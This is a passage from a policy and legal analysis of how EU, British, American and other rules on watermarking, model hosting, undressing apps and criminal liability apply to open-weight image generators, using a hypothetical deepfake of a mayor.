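| Runs its own model in its own product | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Builds on another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
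| Runs an open model on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Uses someone else's model under its own brand without naming it | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| **All** | **50** | **19 (38%)** | **9 (18%)** |

Most of the marks were weak. Twelve systems used metadata and only eight used an invisible watermark, including one that used both. Nine systems had visible labels, but users could turn them off or pay to avoid them in five, so only four systems (8%) always showed a visible label on their pictures.

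The Hugging Face results are the most relevant to open weights. Five of the ten systems there were popular open models that visitors could run on the model's page. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark in pictures from any of the five, including FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion, even though the developers of such models often mark pictures on their own services.

The study may have missed some watermarks, since a company can use one without disclosing it or publishing a detector. It also covers a period before there was any penalty, so it shows how much providers had to change, not how many now break the law. The label figures are even weaker evidence about compliance, because the duty to label falls on the professional who uses the app, not on its provider.

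### What signatories of the Code of Practice must do

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but does not describe a mark that meets this standard. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in its final form in June, provides that detail. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, and the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that their marks meet the Act's standard, and they may get more requests for information from the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

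A provider of an image, audio or video generator that signs the Code commits to four main things:

- It marks its output in two ways, with digitally signed metadata and with an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all the legal requirements.
- It offers a free way to check content for its marks, and makes this available to the general public if the public may see the content.
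- It tests whether the marks survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, and how they stand up to deliberate attempts to remove or forge them.
- By 2 February 2027, it makes its detector work with those of other providers, for instance through a public signal in the picture that shows which detector to use.

According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, C2PA is the only technology that currently meets the description of signed metadata. The law firm Bristows reports that OpenAI combines C2PA with Google's SynthID watermark and a public checking tool.

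All of this suits a company that runs its own model, but the provisions that would matter most for open weights became weaker during drafting. The first draft, from December 2025, suggested that developers of open-weight models should encode marks in the weights during training, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* reported a softer second draft in March. The final version only "encouraged" signatories who provide generative models to put watermarks in the model, and Bontcheva and colleagues define that word as meaning the measure is purely voluntary. The Code could not demand more, because the Act's marking duty does not cover models on their own.

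Signatories also promise to prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, usually in their terms of use. For systems and models under free and open-source licences, a note in the documentation is enough. Alibaba could therefore sign the Code and still release Z-Image under Apache 2.0, which would conflict with a contractual ban on removing marks. However, a user who ignores the note breaks no promise to the developer.

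A digital signature on metadata is trustworthy only if the signing key stays secret. If a program on a user's own computer contained its provider's key, the user could extract it and sign a genuine photograph as AI-generated, or attach false details to a fake. The Code therefore does not require signatories to keep the key secure where the setting makes that impossible, and it gives local use as an example. The watermark matters more in that case, because people have less reason to trust the signature.

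On 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories of the part for providers. They include Black Forest Labs but not Alibaba, Lightricks or Tencent, which publish Z-Image, LTX and HunyuanVideo respectively. Black Forest Labs must mark pictures from its own hosted generators, but its signature does not oblige it to put marks in the weights of FLUX.2 [dev].

### How far "technically feasible" excuses a provider

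Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their output. A separate sentence sets how good the marks must be, and the words "as far as this is technically feasible" apply only to that sentence. A provider who adds no mark therefore cannot rely on those words just because every known mark has weaknesses.

The limit gives the app builder in the mayor's case little help, because the builder can mark every picture on its own servers whatever the weights contain. A user may still damage the marks by editing the finished picture, but the builder has to choose marks that are as durable as current techniques allow.

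A company that distributes a program with a model inside has a stronger case. If the program adds robust marks to its pictures unless someone rewrites the program, the company could argue, as a developer could in California, that it has done everything feasible. The Code's robustness tests support this argument, since they mostly concern what happens to content after the system has marked it. The argument would fail if the program had a switch to turn the marks off, because leaving the switch out is plainly feasible.

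An authority could reply that signatories must test for threats that reflect how people use the system, and that deleting a line of code is an obvious threat to a downloadable program. On this view, the company should use a model with a mark in the weights if a good one exists. Stable Signature makes adding such a mark quick, since the fine-tuning takes about a minute. The argument is weaker on durability, because there is no agreed test of how long such marks should last when people train the model further. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that providers have to rely on their own testing until common benchmarks emerge, and that much will depend on how authorities assess the results.

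The legal standard could become stricter without any change to the Act, because Article 50(2) refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If researchers produced a mark that reliably survived ordinary fine-tuning, a company that shipped only a removable marking step would find it harder to argue that it had done the best it could. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* states that the European Commission plans to review it at least every two years. A developer who publishes only weights would still have no duty to adopt the better mark, but companies that build on its model would have a reason to ask for it.

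The fallback for pictures without marks is forensic detection, which looks for traces that AI leaves by accident. Bontcheva and colleagues judged that it was not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements. If a private person makes the fake picture of the mayor at home with a model that doesn't mark its output, a platform may have no reliable technical way to recognise it as AI-generated.

The paid consultant who runs the model at home is probably required, as the system's provider, to mark its output, and cannot use the limit as an excuse. Existing software can easily add a watermark to a finished picture, and only the consultant could leave it out.

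## What are the sites that host models responsible for?

If someone makes the fake picture of the mayor at home, the site that supplied the model and the adapter is the last company that could have stopped them. The site's duties depend mainly on whether it only stores files or also runs models for visitors. A site that only stores files usually has to remove illegal ones once it knows about them. A site that offers its own image generator is the provider of an AI system under the EU AI Act, like any other app developer.

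### Storing a model and running one

Hugging Face hosts both models and finished tools. *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, explains that developers download models from the site's repositories and build their own interfaces around them. The finished tools, called "Spaces", are used in a web browser, mostly without any coding. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that the site had over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026.

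A dispute from 2022 shows why it matters whether a site only offers a model for download or also runs it. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it on its page. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, first suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features for trying and launching it online, which would have limited it to people who could run it themselves. Staff later blocked access to it completely.

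Under the AI Act, a stored model is not a system, so storing it does not make the site a provider. A Space is a system because it joins a model to an interface. Its provider is probably the person who published it, since they assembled it and offer it under their own account. The provider must mark the pictures the Space makes and, since December, meet the EU ban's test for safeguards against sexual fakes. A hobbyist could argue that a free Space is not a commercial activity.

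Hugging Face's role in Spaces is closer to that of a web host, because it supplies the computers but does not develop other people's tools or present them as its own. It is the provider of tools it builds itself, such as its chat service, HuggingChat Omni. Models that visitors can run directly on the model's page are harder to classify, because the site may have supplied the interface that turned the model into a system.

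| What the site does | Example | Likely provider of an AI system | What the site can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores a model or adapter | The mayor's adapter on Civitai | Nobody, until someone builds a system with it | The listing, the uploader's account and the terms of access |
| Runs a tool that a user built | A Hugging Face Space | The user who published the tool | The same, and whether the tool keeps running |
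| Runs its own generator | Civitai's image generator | The site | Every request and every picture |

### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

Bouchaud and Semenzin did their research for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. For Spaces that produce images or video, they had a language model search the source code for safeguards. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. The few with a check mostly used a ready-made function from Stable Diffusion that detects sexually explicit images and withholds them.

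A tool without filters would be less dangerous if the model behind it refused such requests. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest by default. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a six-word request for a topless version. Seven of the nine models complied. The sample is small, and the ranking uses Hugging Face's own measure of relevance, although press reports described these tools as the most used. Given what the code review found, a request that the model accepts will usually meet no other obstacle.

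The researchers also published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests for a week and returned an error message instead of a picture. They collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

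Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their tools as sexual. That is open to question because they recorded nothing that identified users, so they could not tell how many people made the requests. One person may have made several, since someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again. The figure is better evidence of what an unfiltered tool attracts than of what most visitors do on Hugging Face.

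### The company's reply

In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain its safeguards by 20 August. Citing WIRED, she wrote that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and was working on it. The company had also reportedly said that it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. Hassan asked for details of that limitation and for the roles of Hugging Face, the Space's operator and the model's developer in preventing misuse.

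The company's technical argument has some merit, because each Space is a separate program that a user wrote. A site that runs a single generator doesn't have this difficulty. OctoML, a company that generated images for Civitai, added a filter that blocked the prompt "woman nude", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The filter was crude, since that prompt does not name a real person.

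Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, propose testing the tools instead of monitoring every request. A program sends a Space a picture of a clothed person and asks for a sexual version. It then checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches, both of which existing open-source software can do. Of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces, 83% use Gradio, a framework that usually lets other programs operate a tool. The researchers built such a system and found several Spaces that could undress people in pictures.

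They concede that some Spaces cannot be queried this way, that the threshold for a matching face is arbitrary, and that the method misses fakes of celebrities made without an input picture. The method also would not stop a user from getting around a filter that works in the test. Still, Hugging Face could use it to find many of the worst tools without reading visitors' requests.

Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

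### Adapters that imitate real people

Abuse of adapters usually happens after they are downloaded. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins and colleagues judged files by their uploaders' names, tags and descriptions, and generated no pictures for ethical reasons. They counted nearly 15 million downloads of Civitai's "Celebrity" files since November 2022.

They also looked more closely at 15,349 files on Civitai and Hugging Face based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, Black Forest Labs' model family. They left out rarely downloaded files and, on Civitai, everything except LoRAs. They labelled each file by hand according to whether its uploader meant it to depict a real person. Of the about 2,000 files meant to do so, 96% depicted women, and they found no suggestion that the people depicted had consented.

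The download figure is only a rough guide to misuse. The researchers saw only public files, so they could not count adapters that people trade privately.

Civitai already prohibited sexual images of identifiable people when Hawkins and colleagues did their research. Many uploaders still signalled a sexual purpose in their tags and descriptions, so the site was not enforcing its rule well.

### Civitai's ban and the payment companies

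Civitai later banned all models of real people under pressure from card payment processors. By July 2025, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media.

The new rule is easier to enforce than the old one because a moderator only has to check whether a file depicts a real person, not guess what the person downloading it will do. It also covers the mayor's adapter, even if the uploader only wanted pictures of bribery. If the mayor found the adapter on Civitai, the quickest remedy would probably be to report it for breaking the site's rules.

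Payment companies can push a site into such a change because the site loses income if customers can't pay by card. However, these companies do not have to weigh the interests of uploaders. The ban also removes adapters that depict consenting actors and adapters used for satire.

Hugging Face has narrower rules. Its content policy prohibits sexual content created "without explicit consent" and all sexual content involving minors. An adapter that only reproduces the mayor's face does not obviously break either rule. eSafety, Australia's regulator, says Hugging Face also changed its terms after eSafety warned it. Uploaders must now take steps to minimise the risk that others will use their files to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Australia thus makes the host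 responsible for enforcing its own terms, but only for these two kinds of material.

Hugging Face seems to rely heavily on outside reports. In 2025, the news site Transformer sent it links to models for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and the company removed some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer's June 2026 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found that most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still appeared to have accounts, though the company had removed some or all of their content.

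### Notices under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosts that serve people in the Union, wherever the company is based. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content a user stores with it if the host does not know about the content, or if it acts "expeditiously" to remove or block the content once it does. The Act sets no deadline in hours, which would matter to a candidate targeted by a deepfake a week before an election. Under Article 8, governments cannot impose a general duty to monitor what users upload.

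Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The person reporting it should give its exact address and explain why it is illegal. The notice gives the host knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. That standard works reasonably well for pictures. It is much harder to apply to models, which, as Gorwa and Veale point out, can contain content but are also tools. Four items from the mayor's case show the difficulty:

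- **A naked fake of the mayor on an adapter's page.** Uploaders can post sample pictures there, and the host can judge these like any other image.
- **A Space that undresses people.** This is a working system, and the EU ban can make it illegal to supply. The host can check the complaint by sending one request. If the Space is a general image editor, though, the host would also have to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, which a notice alone may not settle.
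- **An adapter for undressing people.** The ban may not cover it because an adapter alone is probably not a system. The Digital Services Act defines illegal content to include information that breaks the law "in relation to an activity", and someone could argue that the adapter's only use is to make forbidden pictures. But a host would need a detailed legal examination to accept that.
- **An adapter that reproduces the mayor's face.** It has lawful uses. The mayor could argue that training it broke data-protection law, but the host could not easily tell from the notice who was right.

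The British offence avoids much of this difficulty for undressing adapters because the file itself can be illegal. Gorwa and Veale wrote that EU laws on platforms and AI left a gap for model-sharing sites. The ban has narrowed that gap for tools that run on a host's computers, but much less for files.

A host can also find it hard to check a suspicious model, because testing it may produce illegal images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes examining the model's weights and internal behaviour, without generating any images, to find out whether someone fine-tuned it on such material. It recommends controlled experiments to test the method, so a host could not yet rely on it.

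Under Article 7, hosts do not lose their protection just because they voluntarily look for illegal content. If they find any, they must act on it. California's hosting rule is less helpful to them because it depends on what a site "knowingly" offers and has no similar protection.

Sites that make users' uploads available to the public must also handle complaints about their decisions and, after a warning, suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are generally exempt from these duties, so a small site could host models that a larger one removes.

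### Hosts as the point of control

The main argument for putting duties on hosts is that there are far fewer hosts than uploaders. Hosts can also act before anyone makes a fake. eSafety compares them to app stores, the "gatekeepers" of distribution. A researcher at AI Forensics, quoted in Hassan's letter, argued that lacking "the means or will to moderate" should not exempt Hugging Face from responsibility for predictable outcomes. The chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, may also weaken the argument that moderation costs too much.

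General-purpose models are the most serious difficulty. No host could sensibly remove Z-Image just because it can draw the mayor taking a bribe. For more specialised files, GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* offers a workable test. It prohibits projects "designed for" making sexual fakes without consent, or that encourage or promote this, and GitHub judges each project in context, including how its makers configured and marketed it. This test would cover an undressing adapter with naked sample pictures, but not a general image editor that undresses people because it has no filter. For those tools, a host could refuse to run any image-editing Space without a filter and still offer the underlying model for download.

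Uploaders can also move, as the 5,000 models that reappeared on Hugging Face show, but this does not mean Civitai's ban was useless. Hawkins and colleagues had found more than 34,000 "Celebrity" files on Civitai, so if the two counts are comparable, only about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. Some of the others may have gone to sites that nobody counted. Still, someone with little skill who wants to make a fake of the mayor will have more trouble if the two largest sites both refuse the adapter.

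Pressure on hosts can also suppress legitimate speech. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* describes how the site took down voice models of China's president but left up those of the American president. 404 Media also asked about Chinese government takedowns. A mayor could similarly press a host to remove a satirist's work. This risk is a reason to require hosts to explain removals and hear appeals, as the Digital Services Act does.

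Researchers also depend on these sites. People who build detectors need fakes from many models, and others study harmful models to recognise their output. Kilcher's 4chan model, for instance, could have helped researchers detect toxic speech. A host could keep such models available but require users to apply for access and explain their purpose. Someone who wants to harm the mayor could lie in the application, so the host would have to check at least some of the answers, which would take staff time and delay genuine researchers.

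## Can the duties be enforced against people who run models themselves?

An authority can usually enforce these duties against someone who runs a model at home only if that person leaves a trail, such as by posting the fake or contacting others about it. Companies that run services are easier to find, but that alone has not stopped them. On 2 December 2026, when the EU ban on sexual deepfakes began to apply, nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still open to visitors from Germany and Italy.

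### What an authority has to prove

Suppose the picture of the mayor taking a bribe appears without a label a week before the election, and the mayor complains. To fine someone for the missing label, the authority must prove that AI made the picture, that the person decided to use the AI system, and that the person is a deployer under the AI Act. To fine someone for a missing mark, it must also identify the system that made the picture, because that system's provider has the duty to mark it.

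Even if the mayor can prove that the meeting never took place, that would not prove a breach of Article 50, because a forger could have made the picture with ordinary editing software. A mark from the app would prove that AI generated it. A picture made on a home computer may have no mark, and forensic detectors are not yet reliable enough to replace one. Some free interface programs save the prompt and the model's name in every picture by default, but users can switch this off, and platforms often strip such data from uploads.

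Identifying the system that made a picture is harder still. Every copy of a model carries the same watermark, so even a mark in the weights of Z-Image-Turbo would show Alibaba only that one of the many downloaded copies had made the picture.

The user's own computer would provide much better evidence, but an investigator has to find it first. The picture depends on the weights, the adapter, the prompt, the settings and the random noise that the model starts from. An investigator who finds all of these on the computer can usually run the program again and get an almost identical picture.

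The search normally starts with the account that posted the picture. Article 10 of the Digital Services Act sets rules for official orders requiring a platform to hand over information about a user. Such an order may reveal a real name, or only a throwaway account opened through a VPN. Even a real name may not be enough, because the person who posted the picture may not have made it, and a campaign that merely shares someone else's fake has no duty to label it. If the picture came from the app, the builder's records could show which account was used to request it. If it came from a home computer, the only record may be on the user's disk, and the user can delete it.

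The AI Act takes many of its inspection powers from an older EU law on product checks, the Market Surveillance Regulation. That law lets inspectors enter premises that a business uses for its trade. They could therefore visit the consultant's office, but not the home of a private person who runs no business there. Police could search that home only if they suspected a crime, and failing to label a picture is not a crime under the Act.

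The last difficulty is that the authority may identify the person responsible and still be unable to impose or collect a fine. A private person who posts the fake has no labelling duty. A consultant working outside the EU does have the duty if the picture is meant for voters in the EU, but the authority may have no practical way to collect a fine.

Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that someone who strips the safeguards from an open model is liable for the result as they would be for a new system. That puts responsibility on the right person, but it doesn't help authorities identify that person.

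### Which authorities enforce the AI Act

Each member state's market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act's rules on systems, including Article 50 and the ban on sexual deepfakes. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and any system whose provider also provides the underlying model.

This division leaves most open-weight cases to national authorities. The AI Office is responsible for enforcement if Black Forest Labs runs its own model on its own website. A national authority is responsible if the app builder in the mayor's case runs a Black Forest Labs model, if a hobbyist runs a Space on Hugging Face, or if a consultant assembles a system at home.

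Many states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test high-risk systems. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). On 17 June, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states with both authorities, 12 that were partly ready and six that had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Soares reported the same month that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the new ban.

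The situation had improved by December, but not everywhere. In the last week of November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). If the mayor's town were in Austria, the mayor would have no designated national authority to complain to.

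Even the states that are ready to enforce the rules have only just started. Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, took on the role in the summer and has received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI work, Köver reports. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI Office only five months before the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

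### How large the fines are for a small firm

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching Article 50, and €35 million or 7% of turnover for breaching the ban. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and, under Article 99(6) of the Act, the lower for small and medium-sized firms.

In the mayor's case, a consultant with an annual turnover of €200,000 risks a fine of at most €6,000 for an unlabelled picture of the bribe, and €14,000 for a sexual fake. An undressing site with a turnover of €5 million risks up to €350,000 under the ban. A campaign that badly wants the picture might accept a €6,000 fine as an expense, especially since the fine would almost certainly come after the vote.

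The lower limit is reasonable because a €15 million fine for one missing notice would destroy a small business. But the people who build apps on open weights, or run them for clients, are often small businesses, so the headline figures are a poor guide to the fines they face. An order to take the system off the market would often hurt an app builder more than a fine, but it would have little effect on a consultant who has already made the picture.

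### The ten largest undressing sites on the first day of the ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports an audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The audit covered the ten most-visited sites that offer to undress people in photographs, which had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide. Nine of the ten were accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December.

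The auditors also uploaded a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist, so that they would not have to undress anyone real. None of the ten sites refused the picture because of its content. Eight started undressing the person without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free. (Austria's Green party, in Die Grünen's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), gives five for the last figure.)

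The main safeguard was a box that users tick to confirm that they have consent. According to Die Grünen, nine of the sites addressed consent only in their terms of use, mostly with such a box. This falls well short of the reliable, provable consent that the legislators expect.

The test does not strictly prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the face in the test picture was artificial. A site could claim that its software recognised this and would have stopped at a real face. That claim seems unlikely to be true, since eight sites began work on a picture of someone who could not have consented. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photographs or legal permission to test them with real pictures that people donate for the purpose.

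A shortage of authorities does not explain why the nine sites were still up. Italy named its market surveillance authority in a law that took effect in October 2025, and Germany's has been in place since the summer. Neither could fairly be expected to have closed a site on the ban's first morning, though legislators had agreed on the ban seven months earlier. The one site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU, yet Estonia had still not named an authority in June. Perhaps the operator closed it because a company inside the EU has more to lose.

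At least two of the ten sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. On that evidence, the ban applies to the sites but probably not to Alibaba. Closing a site would not affect the weights, and the operator could set up the same service at another address. The Next Web makes the same objection to app bans in general, because the underlying model stays available for download.

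Well-known companies help the sites run. All ten use Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, and eight let visitors log in with a Google account. At least five accept payment through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. Someone who has downloaded the same model and runs it at home needs none of these companies.

### Lawsuits and penalties against app operators

American, British and Italian authorities used more general laws against undressing sites before the EU ban. The largest case is in San Francisco, where City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024 under California's law on unfair business practices. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, Chiu's office had settled with one operator, Briver LLC, for $100,000 and said that ten sites were offline or no longer accessible in California.

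That is a real result, but some operators may only have blocked Californian visitors, and the fine was small compared with the traffic. Demand seems to have continued, since the December 2026 audit found that ten sites together still drew tens of millions of visits in a month.

Victims have found it harder than the city to bring a case. In October 2025, a teenager in New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff, an undressing app that a classmate had used on her photographs. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the people who run it are reportedly in Belarus. In January 2026, her lawyers were still trying to serve the company with court papers. Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company in October 2025 to stop processing Italian users' data, which was quicker than a lawsuit, but the authority has the same trouble reaching the people in charge.

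Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind an undressing app called CrushAI in June 2025, after the company had repeatedly got advertisements past Meta's reviewers. The researcher Alexios Mantzarlis had counted more than 8,000 of these advertisements in the first two weeks of that year. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* describes the problem as still widespread on Meta's services after the suit, and the December audit found Meta advertisements for the platform behind one of the ten sites.

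In November 2025, the British media regulator Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000. The company ran a site that digitally undressed people in photos, but the fine was for failing to check visitors' ages. That kind of breach is often easier to prove, because authorities only have to visit the site and don't need a victim, a fake or a test of the model.

None of these cases involved someone who ran a model only for their own use. Each target had a web address, and most took payments or bought advertisements. Even so, several operators were hard to identify or bring to court.

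### Criminal law and the private user

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up to €35M* that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to undress people, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting purely privately. Criminal law can fill part of this gap because it usually applies to people whether or not they have a business.

Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women, will require most EU member states to criminalise "producing, manipulating or altering and subsequently making accessible to the public" sexual material of a person without their consent (quoted in Seck and Maier), if this is likely to cause the person serious harm. They must write the offence into national law by 14 June 2027. Many member states already punish such acts, and they can go further than the Directive requires.

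The offence requires less proof than Article 50. A prosecutor must prove who made and published the picture, that the person depicted did not consent, and that serious harm was likely, but not that AI made the picture or which model it came from. A private person who makes a sexual fake of the mayor and posts it therefore gains no legal advantage from having run the model at home. If they never publish it, they do not commit this offence, although in Britain creating the image would already be a crime.

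The Directive does not cover the picture of the bribe, which is not sexual, but Italian law does. Since October 2025, anyone in Italy who harms a person by spreading AI-falsified images, video or voices that could pass as genuine has faced one to five years in prison. A private person in Italy could therefore go to prison for posting a picture that Article 50 does not require them to label. Prosecutors would have to prove that AI made the picture, which is again harder because the mark is missing. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, also objects that the Italian offence depends on the victim's complaint and targets the person who spreads the fake, not the tools behind it.

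Prosecutions show how police find people who make illegal images at home. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a man in Wisconsin with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. Investigators found him because he had allegedly sent some to a 15-year-old on Instagram, which reported his account. The same year, a British court jailed a man for 18 years after he used software with AI functions to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. He had offered to make one for an undercover police officer. In both cases, investigators found the man through his conversations with other people and did not have to trace an image back to a model.

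In February 2025, the judge in the American case dismissed the charge of possessing the images, because the Supreme Court has long protected the possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed the dismissal, and the charges of producing and distributing the images remained. An American law against generating a sexual fake of an adult at home could meet the same objection, although a fake of a real person harms someone in a way that an image of an invented figure does not.

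Police can also pursue users in large numbers. South Korean police caught several hundred people over sexual deepfakes in 2024, most of them teenagers. Many of the fakes came from automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram, so police often had a service or chat group to investigate. They are less likely to have such a lead when someone makes a fake with a downloaded model and shows it to nobody.

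### Have the laws reduced the number of fakes?

Shultz searched sites known for sexual deepfakes for the names of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the EU. The audit found that 138 women (about one in 14) and nine men (about one in 500) were depicted on such sites or associated with them. Countries with specific laws on deepfakes did not have lower figures.

Shultz takes this as a sign of poor enforcement, not bad laws. The data fit that explanation, but other explanations are possible. The sites are international, so an Italian law may do little about a page posted from abroad. Some of the laws are also recent, and the search results include old material. More than a month after authorities seized one large site, Google still listed 47 of its records.

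*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a later search covering all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes, but found hosted images of only eight. Twenty-two appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait and biography next to a link to an undressing tool. A visitor can make a new fake in a few clicks, so such a page can do harm without hosting any illegal images.

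The present rules mostly take effect after someone finds a fake and reports it, which makes them hard to apply to gateway sites. Shultz points out that removing content cannot stop harm that occurs earlier, when people make the fakes, often with tools they have downloaded. The later study proposes that the EU ban cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. Authorities would still have to find the people who misuse models on home computers.

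### What enforcement has achieved against each party

The table is current as of early December 2026. The newest rules are too recent to judge, since the EU ban is days old and the British offence of making tools for intimate fakes dates from June.

| Party | Has enforcement worked? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer who publishes only weights | There is little to enforce in the EU, where the duties attach to systems. | At least two of the ten largest undressing sites use a model they label as Qwen. |
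| Fine-tuner | Barely. Private companies have done more than authorities. | Payment companies pushed Civitai to ban models of real people, and thousands of the files moved elsewhere. |
| Host | Not yet clear. | A French official referred the findings on Hugging Face to the Commission, which is examining them. |
| App builder | Partly, where the operator is within reach. | Ten sites closed or left California after the San Francisco suit, but nine of the ten largest were open in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. |
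| Professional user at home | Untested for labelling. The authority must first connect the user to the picture. | Three states still lacked a proper framework to enforce the Act in late November. |
| Private user at home | Sometimes, for sexual images, once the user sends or publishes them. Rarely before that. | The American and British prosecutions began with the users' contact with other people. |

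## Who should answer when the maker of a fake cannot be found?

Suppose someone posts the picture of the mayor taking a bribe from a throwaway account, nobody traces the account, and the mayor loses the election. The mayor has a good defamation claim but no one to sue for making the picture. The mayor could try suing the companies and volunteers who supplied the model, the adapter, the app or the hosting, but under current law would probably get nothing from any of them. The EU's new product liability rules cover defective software, but not damage to a reputation. American courts have not settled whether AI companies are liable for what their models produce. People who want to close this gap disagree about who should pay.

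### Software as a product in the EU

Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm that its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this liability to software. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for national laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The 1985 rules still apply to products released earlier, such as the current versions of Z-Image and FLUX.2 [dev].

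The Directive covers AI systems, whether they run on a customer's device or on a server, and recital 13 treats a provider under the AI Act as a manufacturer, so the app builder in the mayor's case is a manufacturer. The picture is not a product, because the Directive excludes the content of media files. Model weights are harder to classify. The legislators also excluded "the mere source code of software", and a developer could argue that weights are only information until a program runs them. But a component can be intangible, and an image app relies mainly on its weights to produce pictures, so a court seems more likely to treat them as a component.

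The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to an open repository does not normally count as commercial, but charging for it does, and so does collecting personal data in exchange, unless the data is used only to improve security or compatibility. A hobbyist who shares the mayor's adapter for free is exempt. Black Forest Labs is probably not exempt, because its licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires businesses to buy a separate licence. Alibaba's position is less certain. Z-Image has an open licence, but Alibaba sells cloud services, and under the Directive even free supply can be commercial.

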